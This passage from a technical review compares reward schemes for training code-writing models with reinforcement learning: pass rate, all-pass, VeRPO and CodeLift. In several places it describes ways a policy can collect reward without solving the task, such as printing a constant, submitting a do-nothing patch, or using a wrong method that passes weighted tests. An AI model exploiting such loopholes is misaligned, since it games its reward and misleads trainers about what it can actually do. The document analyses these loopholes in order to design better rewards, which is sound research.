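The schedule failed on a harder family, PREPEND, where the program must put a given sequence at the front of the tape. The pass rate rose a little and leveled off, and full passes stayed at zero. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the family's difficulty relative to the model's ability. The tests may also have given little guidance. Programs can add symbols only at the end, so a solution has to add the new sequence, move every original symbol from the front to the back, and stop at the right point. A program that only adds the sequence earns some credit without doing the other two steps, because its output is correct for the empty tape and for a few tapes that read the same with the sequence at either end.

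### The same schedule on contest problems

Li and colleagues tried this order of rewards on their mixture of LeetCode and LiveCodeBench problems. They trained the DeepSeek 7B model on the pass rate for 256 of its 768 steps and on the all-pass reward for the remaining 512:

| Reward | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| All-pass throughout | 40.6% | 57.6% |
| Pass rate throughout | 40.9% | 55.6% |
| Pass rate for 256 steps, then all-pass | 40.6% | 57.8% |

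The 0.2-point gain in pass@16 amounts to one problem out of 403. Switching did recover the two points the model lost when it trained on the pass rate throughout, but that loss could also be due to chance.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, training on the pass rate alone brought no lasting gain in full passes. The all-pass reward alone brought no improvement on HAS, but it worked from the start for the DeepSeek model. That model could already solve many of its contest problems, so a warm-up could add little.

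About a fifth of the contest problems stayed unsolved under both rewards. A warm-up is less useful for these than for HAS because contest problems have little in common. A full pass on a problem about trees teaches a model little about one on scheduling. Every HAS puzzle has the same solution with different colors, so one full pass makes the other 741 training problems easier.

In the 512 all-pass steps of the contest run, each problem came up about nine times, and the model wrote about 150 programs for it. If the chance of a full pass on an unsolved problem was 1 in 10,000, the model had a 1.5% chance of producing one during those steps. At the same rate, the 450 flat steps on HAS would produce about 35 full passes, all of them examples of one method.

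*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a similar pooling effect in an invented world with very small models (up to 85 million parameters). The models had to learn to change course after their own failures, and they did so only when the number of successful groups in training passed a threshold. Successes under any of the world's rules counted toward the threshold because they all strengthened the same mechanism. Below it, training only reinforced existing habits. For a stalled run, the paper suggests increasing the budget, revisiting the same problems, and continuing the run instead of restarting it.

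Other schedules start with goals even easier than passing a test. *DHRCL* (Wang, Li and Cheng, 2026) first emphasizes valid syntax, then programs that run without errors, and finally the pass rate together with similarity to a reference solution. Over three seeds, Qwen3-8B averaged 50.3% pass@1, 1.1 points more than with the best competing reward. The similarity reward accounts for 0.6 points of the final score. The method also changes how much each token contributes to the update, and it never switches to the all-pass reward.

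In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models on hard problems, moving the reward from output format to syntax, then to automatic checks that don't run the program, and finally to test results. Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 72.6% across five sets of test problems under the version of this schedule with the strictest rule for advancing to the next stage, the same as rewarding test results from the start. Both experiments began with models that could already write working programs, so they provide little evidence about problems where no attempt passes every test.

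### Small models that rarely write valid programs

A very small model can fail long before its program reaches a test. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, worked with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and gave credit in stages:

| What the program does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Has a syntax error | 0 |
| Has valid syntax | 0.2 |
| Runs without crashing | 0.4 |
| Prints something | 0.6 |
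| Passes some or all tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × pass rate |

The reward was meant to separate near misses, such as a program that computes the answer but never prints it, from programs that don't run. But a program can earn most of the reward without solving anything. One that prints zero for every input gets at least 0.6, and passing half the tests adds only 0.2.

This first study was a pilot with 20 problems. Sijwali and Saha's larger follow-up, *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models (WIP)*, used 100 problems with one attempt at each. When training moved from a pass-or-fail reward to partial credit on a schedule, the model wrote code with valid syntax on 63% of problems and passed at least one test on 9%. When training used partial credit from the start, the model wrote valid syntax on 27%. With the pass-or-fail reward alone, the model did worse than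 before reinforcement learning.

These figures do not measure full correctness. A program can have valid syntax and do nothing useful, or pass one test by printing a constant that happens to be correct. The pilot used the same lenient measure, and Sijwali and Saha wrote that a larger evaluation should also report how often programs pass every test.

The schedule also puts partial credit last, the reverse of the order that worked on HAS. The schedule's success may be due more to extra training than to the order. In the pilot, the best model had continued from an earlier reinforcement learning run and wrote valid syntax on 12 of the 20 problems, while a model trained afresh did so on 5. The result suggests that partial credit can teach a weak model to write programs that run, but it is not evidence that such a model goes on to solve problems.

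### When should early partial credit lead to full passes?

Suppose a correct program needs five parts, and the model gets each part right 10% of the time, independently. Its chance of a full pass is then 1 in 100,000. If different tests check different parts, training on the pass rate might raise the success rate on each part to 50%. The chance of a full pass would then be about 3%, and about 40% of groups of 16 samples would contain at least one, which is plenty for training with the all-pass reward.

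Now suppose nearly all the tests check the same part. Training might perfect that part without improving the others. The pass rate would be close to 1, but the chance of a full pass would still be only 1 in 10,000. For partial credit to help, the tests have to reward several of the steps a full solution needs, and the model has to be able to combine those steps in one program.

Experiments outside programming gave similar results. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model had about a 0.5% chance of producing a target behavior. Training that rewarded only complete success failed, while a reward for partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. In another experiment, the researchers first trained a model away from the correct answers. With partial credit, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never produced an exact match. Trainers therefore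 have to count full passes separately, because the pass rate can rise without them.

Partial credit must also be available before the first success, and some rewards called "dense" are not. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small model to find a path through a network with ten branches of ten nodes each. Two of their methods scored each reasoning step by how much it changed the chance of success. No attempt succeeded, so every step scored zero. A pass rate avoids this because a program can pass one test without passing the rest.

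A signal that varies is not enough either. When Prakash and Buvanesh used stronger models to score the steps, about half the scores were no longer zero, but the model still learned nothing useful and often ended up repeating the same characters.

Training succeeded when it mixed in easier networks, with five branches of five nodes, and rewarded only complete success. The easier problems had to require the same method as the hard ones. Networks with just two branches taught the model to check two branches and then answer, which fails when there are ten. Sun and colleagues found the same with HAS. Training first on REGEX, which also involves matching patterns, led to near-complete mastery without any pass-rate stage, but training first on COMPR, a family of similar difficulty about comparing binary numbers, did not. Suitable easier problems can replace partial credit, but if none exist, partial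 credit has the advantage of using tests that are already available.

The timing of the switch also matters, and Sun and colleagues give no general rule for it. A trainer could wait until the pass rate levels off and then sample programs to see whether any are full passes. If 1 program in 10,000 is a full pass, the trainer would need to sample about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding one, which is about the number produced in 39 training steps on HAS. If there are no full passes, switching would probably just bring back the silent groups.

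After the switch, the run needs enough steps to get through the flat stretch. A trainer who stopped the HAS run 400 steps after the switch would have concluded that the method had failed. Reusing successful answers can shorten the flat stretch. Sun and colleagues saved these answers and added up to three of them to the group when the same problem came up again. The jump came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level, probably because it was learning from answers that an older version of itself had written.

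## Does it help to give harder tests more weight?

Giving harder tests more weight has brought no clear gain by itself. VeRPO, a method that does this among other things, beat the all-pass reward by 8.8 points on Codeforces problems. But when its developers replaced or removed one part at a time, the results suggested that the gain came mostly from the other parts.

Giving harder tests more weight is appealing because partial credit helps only if it rewards progress on what the model still gets wrong, and the pass rate often rewards what it has already mastered. Wang and colleagues, who developed VeRPO, call a test easy if more than 80% of the model's programs pass it. Before training, more than 90% of the tests were easy for Qwen3-8B on 53% of the problems in TACO, 58% of those in CodeContests and 57% of those in PrimeIntellect. As training went on, many tests of medium difficulty became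 easy too.

### Points for each level of difficulty

For *MiMo* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters, the Chinese company Xiaomi borrowed a scoring rule from the International Olympiad in Informatics. Contestants there earn points for each subtask they complete, even if they can't solve the whole problem. Most test suites aren't divided into subtasks, so Xiaomi's team built a substitute:

1. Several models write many programs for each problem.
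2. For each test, the team calculates the share of these programs that pass it.
3. The team sorts the tests into levels by this share. The tests that the fewest programs pass form the hardest level.
4. Each level is worth a fixed number of points.

The reward has two forms. The soft form divides each level's points equally among its tests, and a program earns the points for each test it passes. The strict form awards a level's points only if the program passes every test in that level and in all easier levels.

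The two forms can disagree sharply, as the largest-product problem shows. Suppose the easy level contains the positive and two-entry tests and is worth 0.2, the medium level contains the repeat and negative tests and is worth 0.3, and the million-entry test alone is worth 0.5:

| Program | Pass rate | Soft | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| B, correct but slow | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
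| C, deletes repeats | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| E, multiplies the two smallest | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.0 |

Program E uses a wrong method that happens to give the right answer on the million-entry test. The soft form therefore ranks E above B, while the strict form gives E no reward because it fails an easy test.

The soft form is a weighted pass rate with fixed weights. The strict form is a sum of all-pass rewards on growing suites: one for the easy tests, one for the easy and medium tests, and one for the whole suite. What a hard test adds therefore depends on whether the easier ones pass, so the strict form can't be written as a pass rate with fixed weights. It resembles Fu and colleagues' scheme, which gives credit up to the first failure, but it orders the tests by measured difficulty. A tester who runs the easiest tests first can still stop at the first failure, since no later test can earn points.

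Levels also limit the damage from copied tests. Each level's total is fixed, so fifty copies of the million-entry test would share the same 0.5 points instead of making up most of the reward.

Xiaomi had a second reason to give partial credit. Its training discards silent groups and generates new ones until the batch is full, so with the all-pass reward it repeatedly generates and discards attempts at the hardest problems.

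*MiMo* compares both forms with a baseline that doesn't use difficulty levels, but only in a chart, with no scores or stated winner in the text. Reinforcement learning raised the model's LiveCodeBench v5 score from 52.3% to 57.8%, but that gain can't be attributed to the test weighting alone because the training also included 100,000 mathematics problems and several changes to GRPO.

### Fixed weights from three other models

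Li and colleagues tested a similar idea alongside their comparison of the pass-rate and all-pass rewards. They had DeepSeek-R1, QwQ, and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model they were training write solutions. For each test, they averaged the three models' pass frequencies, giving more weight to models with a higher pass@1. Within each problem, they labeled the third of the tests with the lowest averages "hard", the third with the highest "easy", and the rest "medium". But if programs passed each test at least 90% of the time, they labeled all the tests easy, and if programs passed each test at most 10% of the time, they labeled them all hard.

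The reward was then a weighted pass rate, with the largest weights on hard tests:

reward of i = Σ w(k)·s(i,k) / Σ w(k)

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, whatever the size of the suite. The results for the DeepSeek 7B model trained with GRPO were:

| Reward | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| All-pass | 40.6% | 57.6% |
| Pass rate, equal weights | 40.9% | 55.6% |
| Pass rate, harder tests weighted more | 40.4% | 55.3% |

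The weighted version scored lowest on both measures, but it trailed the equal-weight version by only 0.5 and 0.3 points, gaps that chance could easily produce. The weights probably made no difference.

One reason may be how the method defines "hard". Suppose nearly every program passes 90 of a problem's 100 tests, with slightly different pass rates for each test. The hardest third contains 33 tests, so at least 23 of them must come from those 90. A test that 95% of programs pass can then get the same weight as one that 5% pass. If Li and colleagues' problems are as skewed toward easy tests as the collections Wang and colleagues measured, this would be common, and much of the extra weight would go to tests the model has little left to learn from.

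The weights also stay fixed while the model improves. The difficulty ratings depend more on the results of stronger models, so a test that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ always pass can be rated fairly easy even if the model in training always fails it.

Li and colleagues call their reward a best-effort approximation of Xiaomi's, because Xiaomi didn't publish the key details. Their version corresponds to the soft form. They didn't try the strict form, which differs more from a pass rate and would be a more informative test.

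Difficulty labels can also come from the person or model that writes the tests. For *TAROT* (2026), a language model wrote four tests per problem, labeled basic, intermediate, complex and edge. The training schedule uses these tiers according to the ability of the model being trained. Such labels describe what a test is meant to check, which may not match how often programs fail it.

### VeRPO: weights that follow the model

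VeRPO, short for verifiable dense reward policy optimization, recalculates the weights for every group. As before, m(k) is the share of the group's programs that pass test k. The method first estimates how many tests are about as hard as test k:

n(k) = Σ exp( −[m(k) − m(j)]² / 2h² ), summed over all tests j

A test with the same pass frequency as test k adds 1 to this count, and one with a very different frequency adds almost nothing. The width h determines how close two frequencies must be to count as similar. In their worked examples, Wang and colleagues set h to half the standard deviation of the tests' pass frequencies.

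The weight of test k is then

w(k) = exp(−α × m(k)) / n(k), with α = 2

The numerator gives harder tests more weight. It falls from 1 for a test that no program passes to 0.14 for one that every program passes, so difficulty alone can change a weight by a factor of at most 7.4. Dividing by n(k) can have a much larger effect, because a suite may contain hundreds of tests of similar difficulty. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

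Standardizing each test separately also takes the weights from the group, but unlike VeRPO it doesn't favor hard tests over easy ones.

A program's partial credit is the sum of the weights of the tests it passes. VeRPO adds an all-pass term to this, and both parts allow for several attempts. In the main experiments, the model could write up to four programs in a row for a problem, with test feedback after each one. If the last program in a series of T attempts passes every test, the series earns 0.95^T, so solving a problem on the first attempt earns 0.95 and solving it on the fourth earns 0.81. A series that never succeeds earns 0. Each attempt t in series i gets the advantage

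A(i,t) = [all-pass reward of series i − mean over all series] + [partial credit of attempt t − mean over all attempts]

VeRPO gives every attempt in a series the same all-pass part, plus a partial-credit part based on that attempt's own test results. A failed first attempt can therefore gain from leading to a correct program, but its own test results can also raise or lower its credit. VeRPO subtracts means but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by a standard deviation.

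Wang and colleagues illustrate the weights with a problem that has 100 easy tests, each passed by 95% of programs, and 10 hard tests, each passed by 20%. Program P passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while program Q passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

The difficulty factor is exp(−1.9) = 0.150 for an easy test and exp(−0.4) = 0.670 for a hard one. The two kinds are so far apart in difficulty that n(k) is 100 for each easy test and 10 for each hard one. The final weights are therefore 0.0015 and 0.067:

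| Reward | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| All-pass | 0 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty factor only | 13.5 | 10.8 |
| VeRPO's partial credit | 0.13 | 0.41 |

The difficulty factor makes a hard test worth 4.5 times as much as an easy one, but there are 100 easy tests and only ten hard ones, so P still scores higher. Dividing by n(k) reverses the order, because it gives the easy tests a combined weight of 0.15 and the hard tests 0.67, however many there are of each. In this example, VeRPO's partial credit works like the soft form of *MiMo*'s reward, with the levels set anew for each group.

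Q may not deserve three times as much credit as P. Q fails half the tests that nearly every other program passes. The test results alone don't show whether it has the right method and a bug that affects simple inputs, or got the hard answers by luck.

### Do easy tests distort the baseline?

Wang and colleagues justify dividing by n(k) with an argument about the baseline, which is the group's mean partial credit, Σ w(k)·m(k). Easy tests supply most of this sum because they are numerous and programs pass them often. According to the paper, a program therefore beats the baseline mainly by passing more easy tests than average, and progress on hard tests matters little. Wang and colleagues call this cardinality bias and prove that the easy tests' share of the baseline grows with the number of easy tests.

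The proof is correct, but the size of the baseline doesn't matter by itself, because the trainer subtracts it. The advantage is

Σ w(k)·s(i,k) − Σ w(k)·m(k) = Σ w(k) × [s(i,k) − m(k)]

Easy tests can distort the update only if some programs fail them. If every program passes test k, then s(i,k) and m(k) are both 1, so the test contributes nothing to any advantage. Adding many such tests would greatly raise the baseline without changing the update.

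The paper's second example shows this. It has 100 easy tests, again passed by 95% of programs, and a single hard test passed by 20%. Programs R and S each pass 90 easy tests, and S also passes the hard one. With the difficulty factor alone, S gets a negative advantage, which Wang and colleagues attribute to easy tests inflating the baseline. Splitting the advantage by kind of test gives:

| Program | From the 100 easy tests | From the hard test | Advantage |
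|---|---|---|---|
| R | (90 − 95) × 0.150 = −0.75 | (0 − 0.2) × 0.670 = −0.13 | −0.88 |
| S | (90 − 95) × 0.150 = −0.75 | (1 − 0.2) × 0.670 = +0.54 | −0.21 |

S falls below the baseline because it fails ten easy tests while the average program fails five, not because of the 90 it passes. If every program passed all 100 easy tests, the baseline would be nearly as high as it is now, but S would have an advantage of +0.54.

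VeRPO's weights shrink the easy tests' contribution from −0.75 to −0.0075 and give S an advantage of +0.53. The weights therefore have the effect Wang and colleagues want, even though the baseline is not the real problem. It is less clear whether S should get a positive advantage, since a correct program has to pass those ten easy tests too.

Easy tests do more harm when the same programs fail many of them. Suppose one program in 20 crashes immediately and fails all 100 easy tests, while the other 19 pass them all. With the difficulty factor alone, the easy tests then add 5 × 0.150 = +0.75 to the advantage of each of the 19. Any of the 19 that fails the hard test still gets an advantage of about +0.61, so the update makes it more likely, and in effect the model mostly learns not to crash. With VeRPO's weights, the same program gets −0.13, and only programs that pass the hard test get a positive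 advantage.

How often this happens depends on how many easy tests are passed by some programs in the group but not others. Wang and colleagues' figures combine these with tests that every program passes. In a group of ten single attempts, a pass frequency above 80% means that either nine or all ten programs pass, and the tests that all ten pass are harmless because they don't distinguish between the programs.

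### Equal difficulty does not mean duplication

Dividing by n(k) makes sense if tests of equal difficulty check the same thing, but they may not. If ten hard tests each expose a different mistake and 20% of programs pass each one, VeRPO gives each test a tenth of the weight it would give a single hard test.

This also means that copied tests can still mislead. In the earlier group of A, B, D and E, where D has a syntax error, half the programs pass the million-entry test, and half pass the positive and repeat tests. VeRPO therefore treats these three as tests of one kind. Adding fifty copies of the million-entry test changes the partial credit as follows:

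| Program | Original five tests | With 50 copies of the million-entry test |
|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| B, correct but slow | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| E, multiplies the two smallest | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| D, does not run | 0 | 0 |

The copies leave almost no weight on the positive and repeat tests, which E fails. The wrong method therefore overtakes the slow one, as it did under the plain pass rate. Preventing this would require comparing *which* programs pass each test, as Luo and colleagues did when they calculated the rank of a table of wrong programs. Two tests with the same pass frequency can have completely different columns in that table.

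When weights are taken from the group, the same program can also earn different rewards at different steps, because a test's weight falls as more programs pass it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) proves that rewards that depend on the rest of the group can lead to updates that don't follow the gradient of any objective. The theory is general and doesn't address unit tests, so how much this matters for VeRPO is unknown.

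### Where VeRPO's gains come from

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on their TACO problems and compared VeRPO with GRPO on the all-pass reward. With one attempt per problem, VeRPO scored 1.26 points higher on average. With up to four attempts, the average gain was 3.13 points. The largest gain was on Codeforces, where VeRPO solved 40.44% of problems and GRPO solved 31.61%.

The single-attempt result is the simpler test of the reward. With only one attempt, the 0.95 discount only rescales the all-pass reward, and no credit has to be divided within a series. That leaves weighted partial credit and VeRPO's choice not to divide by the standard deviation. The gain was 1.26 points, and differences of about that size in the earlier comparisons of pass-rate and all-pass rewards could have been due to chance.

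With several attempts, VeRPO differs from the baseline in more ways. Wang and colleagues' ablations separate some of them (all figures are pass@1 in percent):

| Training reward | HumanEval Plus | BigCodeBench, full | LiveCodeBench V6 | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the all-pass reward | 91.2 | 60.9 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| VeRPO's all-pass term only | 91.6 | 61.6 | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| All-pass term and plain pass rate | 92.1 | 61.2 | 32.0 | 35.8 |
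| All-pass term and difficulty factor only | 91.3 | 60.0 | 30.6 | 35.1 |
| Full VeRPO | 93.1 | 62.5 | 33.1 | 40.4 |

The method in the second row gives no partial credit, but it accounts for 3.1 of the 8.8 points gained on Codeforces. Its reward differs from the first row's in that it is discounted for extra attempts and, if the GRPO runs used GRPO's usual formula, is not divided by the standard deviation. That division seems to matter, since restoring it in full VeRPO lowered the Codeforces score from 40.4% to 38.1%.

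Giving each attempt its own pass rate adds another 1.1 points on Codeforces. Replacing the equal test weights with VeRPO's then adds the final 4.7 points there, and 1.0 to 1.3 points on each of the other three sets. This last comparison is the best evidence that the choice of test weights can matter, because both runs use the same all-pass term and score every attempt separately.

But the gain also depends on dividing by n(k). With the difficulty factor alone, the model did worse than with the plain pass rate on all four sets, and also on the hard part of BigCodeBench (43.2% against 44.3%). It even did slightly worse than with no partial credit on every set except Codeforces. Adding the division brought large improvements.

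Part of that improvement may come from the scale of the rewards. In their worked examples, Wang and colleagues sum the difficulty weights without dividing by the total. If the training runs did the same, a problem with 100 easy tests would offer up to 15 points of partial credit, against at most 0.95 for passing every test. Partial credit would far outweigh the all-pass term, and problems with large test suites would dominate the batch. Dividing by n(k) also prevents both effects. A fairer version of the difficulty-only reward would divide by the total weight, as Li and colleagues did.

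The same paper also reports runs with partial credit alone, without the all-pass term:

| Training reward | HumanEval Plus | BigCodeBench, full | BigCodeBench, hard | LiveCodeBench V6 | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pass (GRPO) | 91.2 | 60.9 | 43.3 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Plain pass rate | 91.7 | 59.5 | 43.5 | 29.6 | 33.4 |
| Difficulty factor only | 91.5 | 59.8 | 41.6 | 30.3 | 35.2 |
| VeRPO's partial credit | 92.3 | 62.1 | 45.2 | 31.1 | 37.6 |

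Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that the plain pass rate and the difficulty factor did worse than even the all-pass reward, especially on demanding sets such as Codeforces. The difficulty factor did do worse on both parts of BigCodeBench and, narrowly, on LiveCodeBench, but it beat the all-pass reward by 3.6 points on Codeforces.

The ablation table also gives a different Codeforces score for the plain pass rate, 33.4% rather than the 29.4% given earlier. According to the paper's introduction, the pass rate did worse than the all-pass reward on Codeforces, which fits only the lower score. If the higher score is right, every form of partial credit that Wang and colleagues tried beat the all-pass reward there.

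The Codeforces results are less likely to be due to chance than the smaller gaps. Wang and colleagues sampled eight programs per problem. For a set of 400 problems, the rule of thumb used earlier gives a standard error of about 0.9 to 1.3 points for the difference between two models, or 1.4 to 1.9 points after adding typical variation between training runs. The 4.7-point gain from VeRPO's weights would be at least twice the larger standard error, while the gains of about one point on the other sets would be less than twice their standard errors.

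The exact size of the lead is less certain. The training curves for Codeforces end at about 40% for VeRPO and 34% for GRPO, a gap of 6 points instead of 8.8. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-4B, VeRPO again beat GRPO on every set, by 3.5 points on average, but the pattern was different:

| Model | HumanEval Plus | BigCodeBench, full | LiveCodeBench V6 | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, gain over GRPO | +1.9 | +1.6 | +2.6 | +8.8 |
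| Qwen3-4B, gain over GRPO | +2.5 | +2.5 | +6.3 | +2.9 |

The consistent gain on two models is encouraging, especially since Wang and colleagues say they did not tune α, the discount or the balance between the two terms. But the largest gain was on Codeforces for one model and on LiveCodeBench for the other, so the 8.8-point gain is not a good guide to what another trainer should expect.

VeRPO also left fewer than 25% of groups without a learning signal, far fewer than the all-pass reward did. This can't explain its lead over the plain pass rate, which also gives a signal to most of the groups that get none under the all-pass reward. That lead must come mainly from which programs the reward favors. Xu and colleagues have since adapted VeRPO's weights to repository repair, which uses a different kind of test.

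The VeRPO ablations don't include a run with α set to 0, which would answer the question most directly. That run would keep the division by n(k) but remove the extra weight for hard tests, so each level of difficulty would count equally. If it matched full VeRPO, the benefit would come from stopping large numbers of similar tests from dominating the reward, and hard tests would not need extra weight.

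## Does the answer change when the model repairs a whole repository?

The answer changes for the plain pass rate. On contest problems, the pass rate did about as well as the all-pass reward, but when Xu and colleagues used it to train a model to repair software projects, the model soon did worse than before training. Their own method, CodeLift, which also gives partial credit but weights the tests differently, beat the all-pass reward by about 3.6 points.

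### Tests that should start passing and tests that must not break

In repository repair, the model gets the code of a whole project and an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. It works as an agent, searching files, editing them and running commands, and submits its changes as a *patch*. The trainer then runs hidden tests on the patched code.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 issues that programmers had already resolved in 12 popular Python projects, with tests taken from each project's history. A *fail-to-pass* test fails before the programmer's fix and passes after it, so it checks whether a model's patch does what the issue asks. A *pass-to-pass* test passes both before and after the fix, so it checks that the model's patch hasn't broken anything.

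Pass-to-pass tests are far more common than fail-to-pass tests, because a project has tests for everything it does and an issue concerns only a small part of that. Issues in *SWE-bench* have an average of 120.8 tests, of which 9.1 are fail-to-pass. A few issues with very many fail-to-pass tests raise that average, and 60% of issues have only one. The median number of pass-to-pass tests is 51. With one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, a patch that changes nothing has a pass rate of 98%, whereas a program that does nothing on a contest problem scores close to zero.

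An invented suite with two fail-to-pass and 18 pass-to-pass tests shows how this affects the reward. Patch N changes nothing. Patch H passes one fail-to-pass test but breaks two pass-to-pass tests. Patch Q passes the same fail-to-pass test and breaks nothing. Patch X passes both fail-to-pass tests but breaks one pass-to-pass test that H left intact.

| Patch | Fail-to-pass | Pass-to-pass | Pass rate | All-pass |
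|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0 of 2 | 18 of 18 | 0.90 | 0 |
| H | 1 of 2 | 16 of 18 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Q | 1 of 2 | 18 of 18 | 0.95 | 0 |
| X | 2 of 2 | 17 of 18 | 0.95 | 0 |

N scores higher than H without changing the code. No patch can score more than 0.10 above N, while a patch with a syntax error in a file that every test loads would lose all of N's 0.90.

Real agents fall into the same range. *WideSWE* (2026) tests agents on changes that span several repositories and reports the two kinds of test separately. One of its sets of tasks has 2,532 fail-to-pass and 18,051 pass-to-pass tests. If the same mix applies to its main results, pooling the tests gives:

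| Agent | Fail-to-pass | Pass-to-pass | Pooled pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0% | 100% | 87.7% |
| Gemini | 8.7% | 97.2% | 86.3% |
| Opus | 47.2% | 92.8% | 87.1% |
| GPT with Codex | 81.7% | 98.8% | 96.7% |

The agent built on Opus passes nearly half of the fail-to-pass tests and still scores slightly below an agent that does nothing.

### How CodeLift weights the tests

Xu and colleagues take their idea from mutation testing, which judges a test by the faulty versions of a program that it catches. CodeLift uses the patches in the current group as its supply of faulty versions:

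1. Run every patch on every test, and record the results in a table with a row for each patch and a column for each test.
2. Merge tests with identical columns into one test group, and patches with identical rows into one patch group.
3. For each test group g, compute d(g), the share of patch groups that fail it.
4. Divide by the total, so that the weights add up to 1: w(g) = d(g) / Σ d(h), summed over all test groups h.
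5. Score each patch by adding up the weights of the test groups it passes.

A test that every patch passes gets no weight, however many such tests there are. This excludes most pass-to-pass tests, because no patch breaks them, while those that some patch breaks get a positive weight. The method therefore doesn't require labels for which tests are fail-to-pass.

Xu and colleagues work through an example with five patches. Two of the tests pass on every patch, so they form one test group, c below. The other test groups contain one test each:

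| | a | b | c (two tests) | d | e | Pass rate | CodeLift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| Patch 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Patch 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Patch 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| Patch 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.7 |
| Patch groups that fail | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | | |
| Weight | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | | |

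Patches 1 and 4 have the same results, so there are four patch groups. Three of them fail test a, three fail b, none fails c, and two each fail d and e. Dividing each count by their total, 10, gives the weights in the last row. Patch 5 passes b, d and e and scores 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7.

The trainer then applies RLOO to the scores, counting patches 1 and 4 separately again. The other four patches average 0.25, so patch 5 gets an advantage of +0.45. With the pass rate, patch 5 would get +0.33, and patches 1 to 4 would all get the same advantage. CodeLift puts patches 1 and 4 slightly ahead of 2 and 3 because only one kind of patch passes test a. If patches 1 and 4 had not been merged for scoring, test a would look easier than test b only because the model happened to write the same patch twice.

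Merging the tests solves the problem of duplicate tests, which VeRPO's weights did not. In the earlier group of programs for the largest-product problem, CodeLift gives 1.0 to the correct program A, 0.6 to both the slow program B and the wrong program E, and 0 to D, which doesn't run. Adding fifty copies of the million-entry test would leave every score unchanged, because the copies would all join the original in one test group.

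An issue in the data-analysis library pandas shows the same effect on real tests. The fix had to add deprecation warnings to three internal classes, remove those classes from a list of exposed names, and keep an existing function working. Three tests check the warnings, one checks the names and one checks the function. Four more tests pass on every patch.

| | Weight | First patch | Second patch |
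|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings (3 tests) | 0.375 | pass | fail |
| Exposed names (1 test) | 0.375 | fail | pass |
| Existing function (1 test) | 0.250 | fail | pass |
| Other tests (4) | 0 | pass | pass |
| Pass rate | | 0.778 | 0.667 |
| CodeLift score | | 0.375 | 0.625 |

The pass rate prefers the patch that gets one of the three behaviors right, because that behavior has three tests.

Which tests are merged depends entirely on the patches the model happens to write. Two tests of unrelated behavior end up in one group if no patch in the sample passes one and fails the other, which is likely with only eight patches. If fifty similar tests have identical results except that one patch gets a different result on the fiftieth, that test becomes a separate group with full weight.

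### Results on two sets of repairs

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on 4,455 issues from R2E-Gym, a collection of Python repair tasks that mostly need changes to a single file. At each of 200 steps, the model wrote eight patches for each of 64 issues. The team then tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked issues from SWE-bench, and on the 266 Python issues in SWE-bench Pro, which need more complex changes across several files. The model made eight attempts at each issue, and an attempt counted as a success only if it passed every test.

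Besides the all-pass reward, the comparison includes a simple correction to the pass rate, the harmonic mean of the two separate pass rates. If f is the share of fail-to-pass tests passed and p the share of pass-to-pass tests, the reward is 2fp/(f + p). A patch that changes nothing has f = 0 and gets nothing. Some versions also give credit for intermediate states of the code, which means that the steps leading to a good intermediate patch can earn credit even if later edits spoil it. The results, in percent, were:

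| Reward | Verified, pass@1 | Verified, pass@4 | Pro, pass@1 | Pro, pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.00 | 43.52 | 12.17 | 27.00 |
| All-pass | 34.63 | 50.36 | 16.54 | 34.16 |
| Harmonic mean | 34.45 | 51.62 | 16.92 | 32.56 |
| Harmonic mean, with intermediate credit | 35.55 | 51.60 | 19.36 | 35.79 |
| VeRPO's weights, with intermediate credit | 34.45 | 49.43 | 19.50 | 36.62 |
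| CodeLift's test weighting alone | 35.83 | 51.37 | 19.88 | 36.69 |
| Full CodeLift, with intermediate credit | 38.30 | 55.84 | 20.16 | 36.84 |

The plain pass rate is missing because Xu and colleagues had decided beforehand to stop any run that stayed below the untrained model's score for 30 steps, and they stopped the pass-rate run at step 50. They stopped a second run for the same reason. It used fixed weights for harder tests, modeled on the scheme Li and colleagues had tried on contest problems.

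Test weighting alone accounts for 1.2 of CodeLift's 3.7-point lead over the all-pass reward on Verified, and for 3.3 of its 3.6-point lead on Pro. Test weighting also beats the harmonic mean whether or not both methods give intermediate credit, by 1.4 and 2.8 points on Verified and by 3.0 and 0.8 on Pro. So the weights seem to help, and not only by correcting the balance between the two kinds of test.

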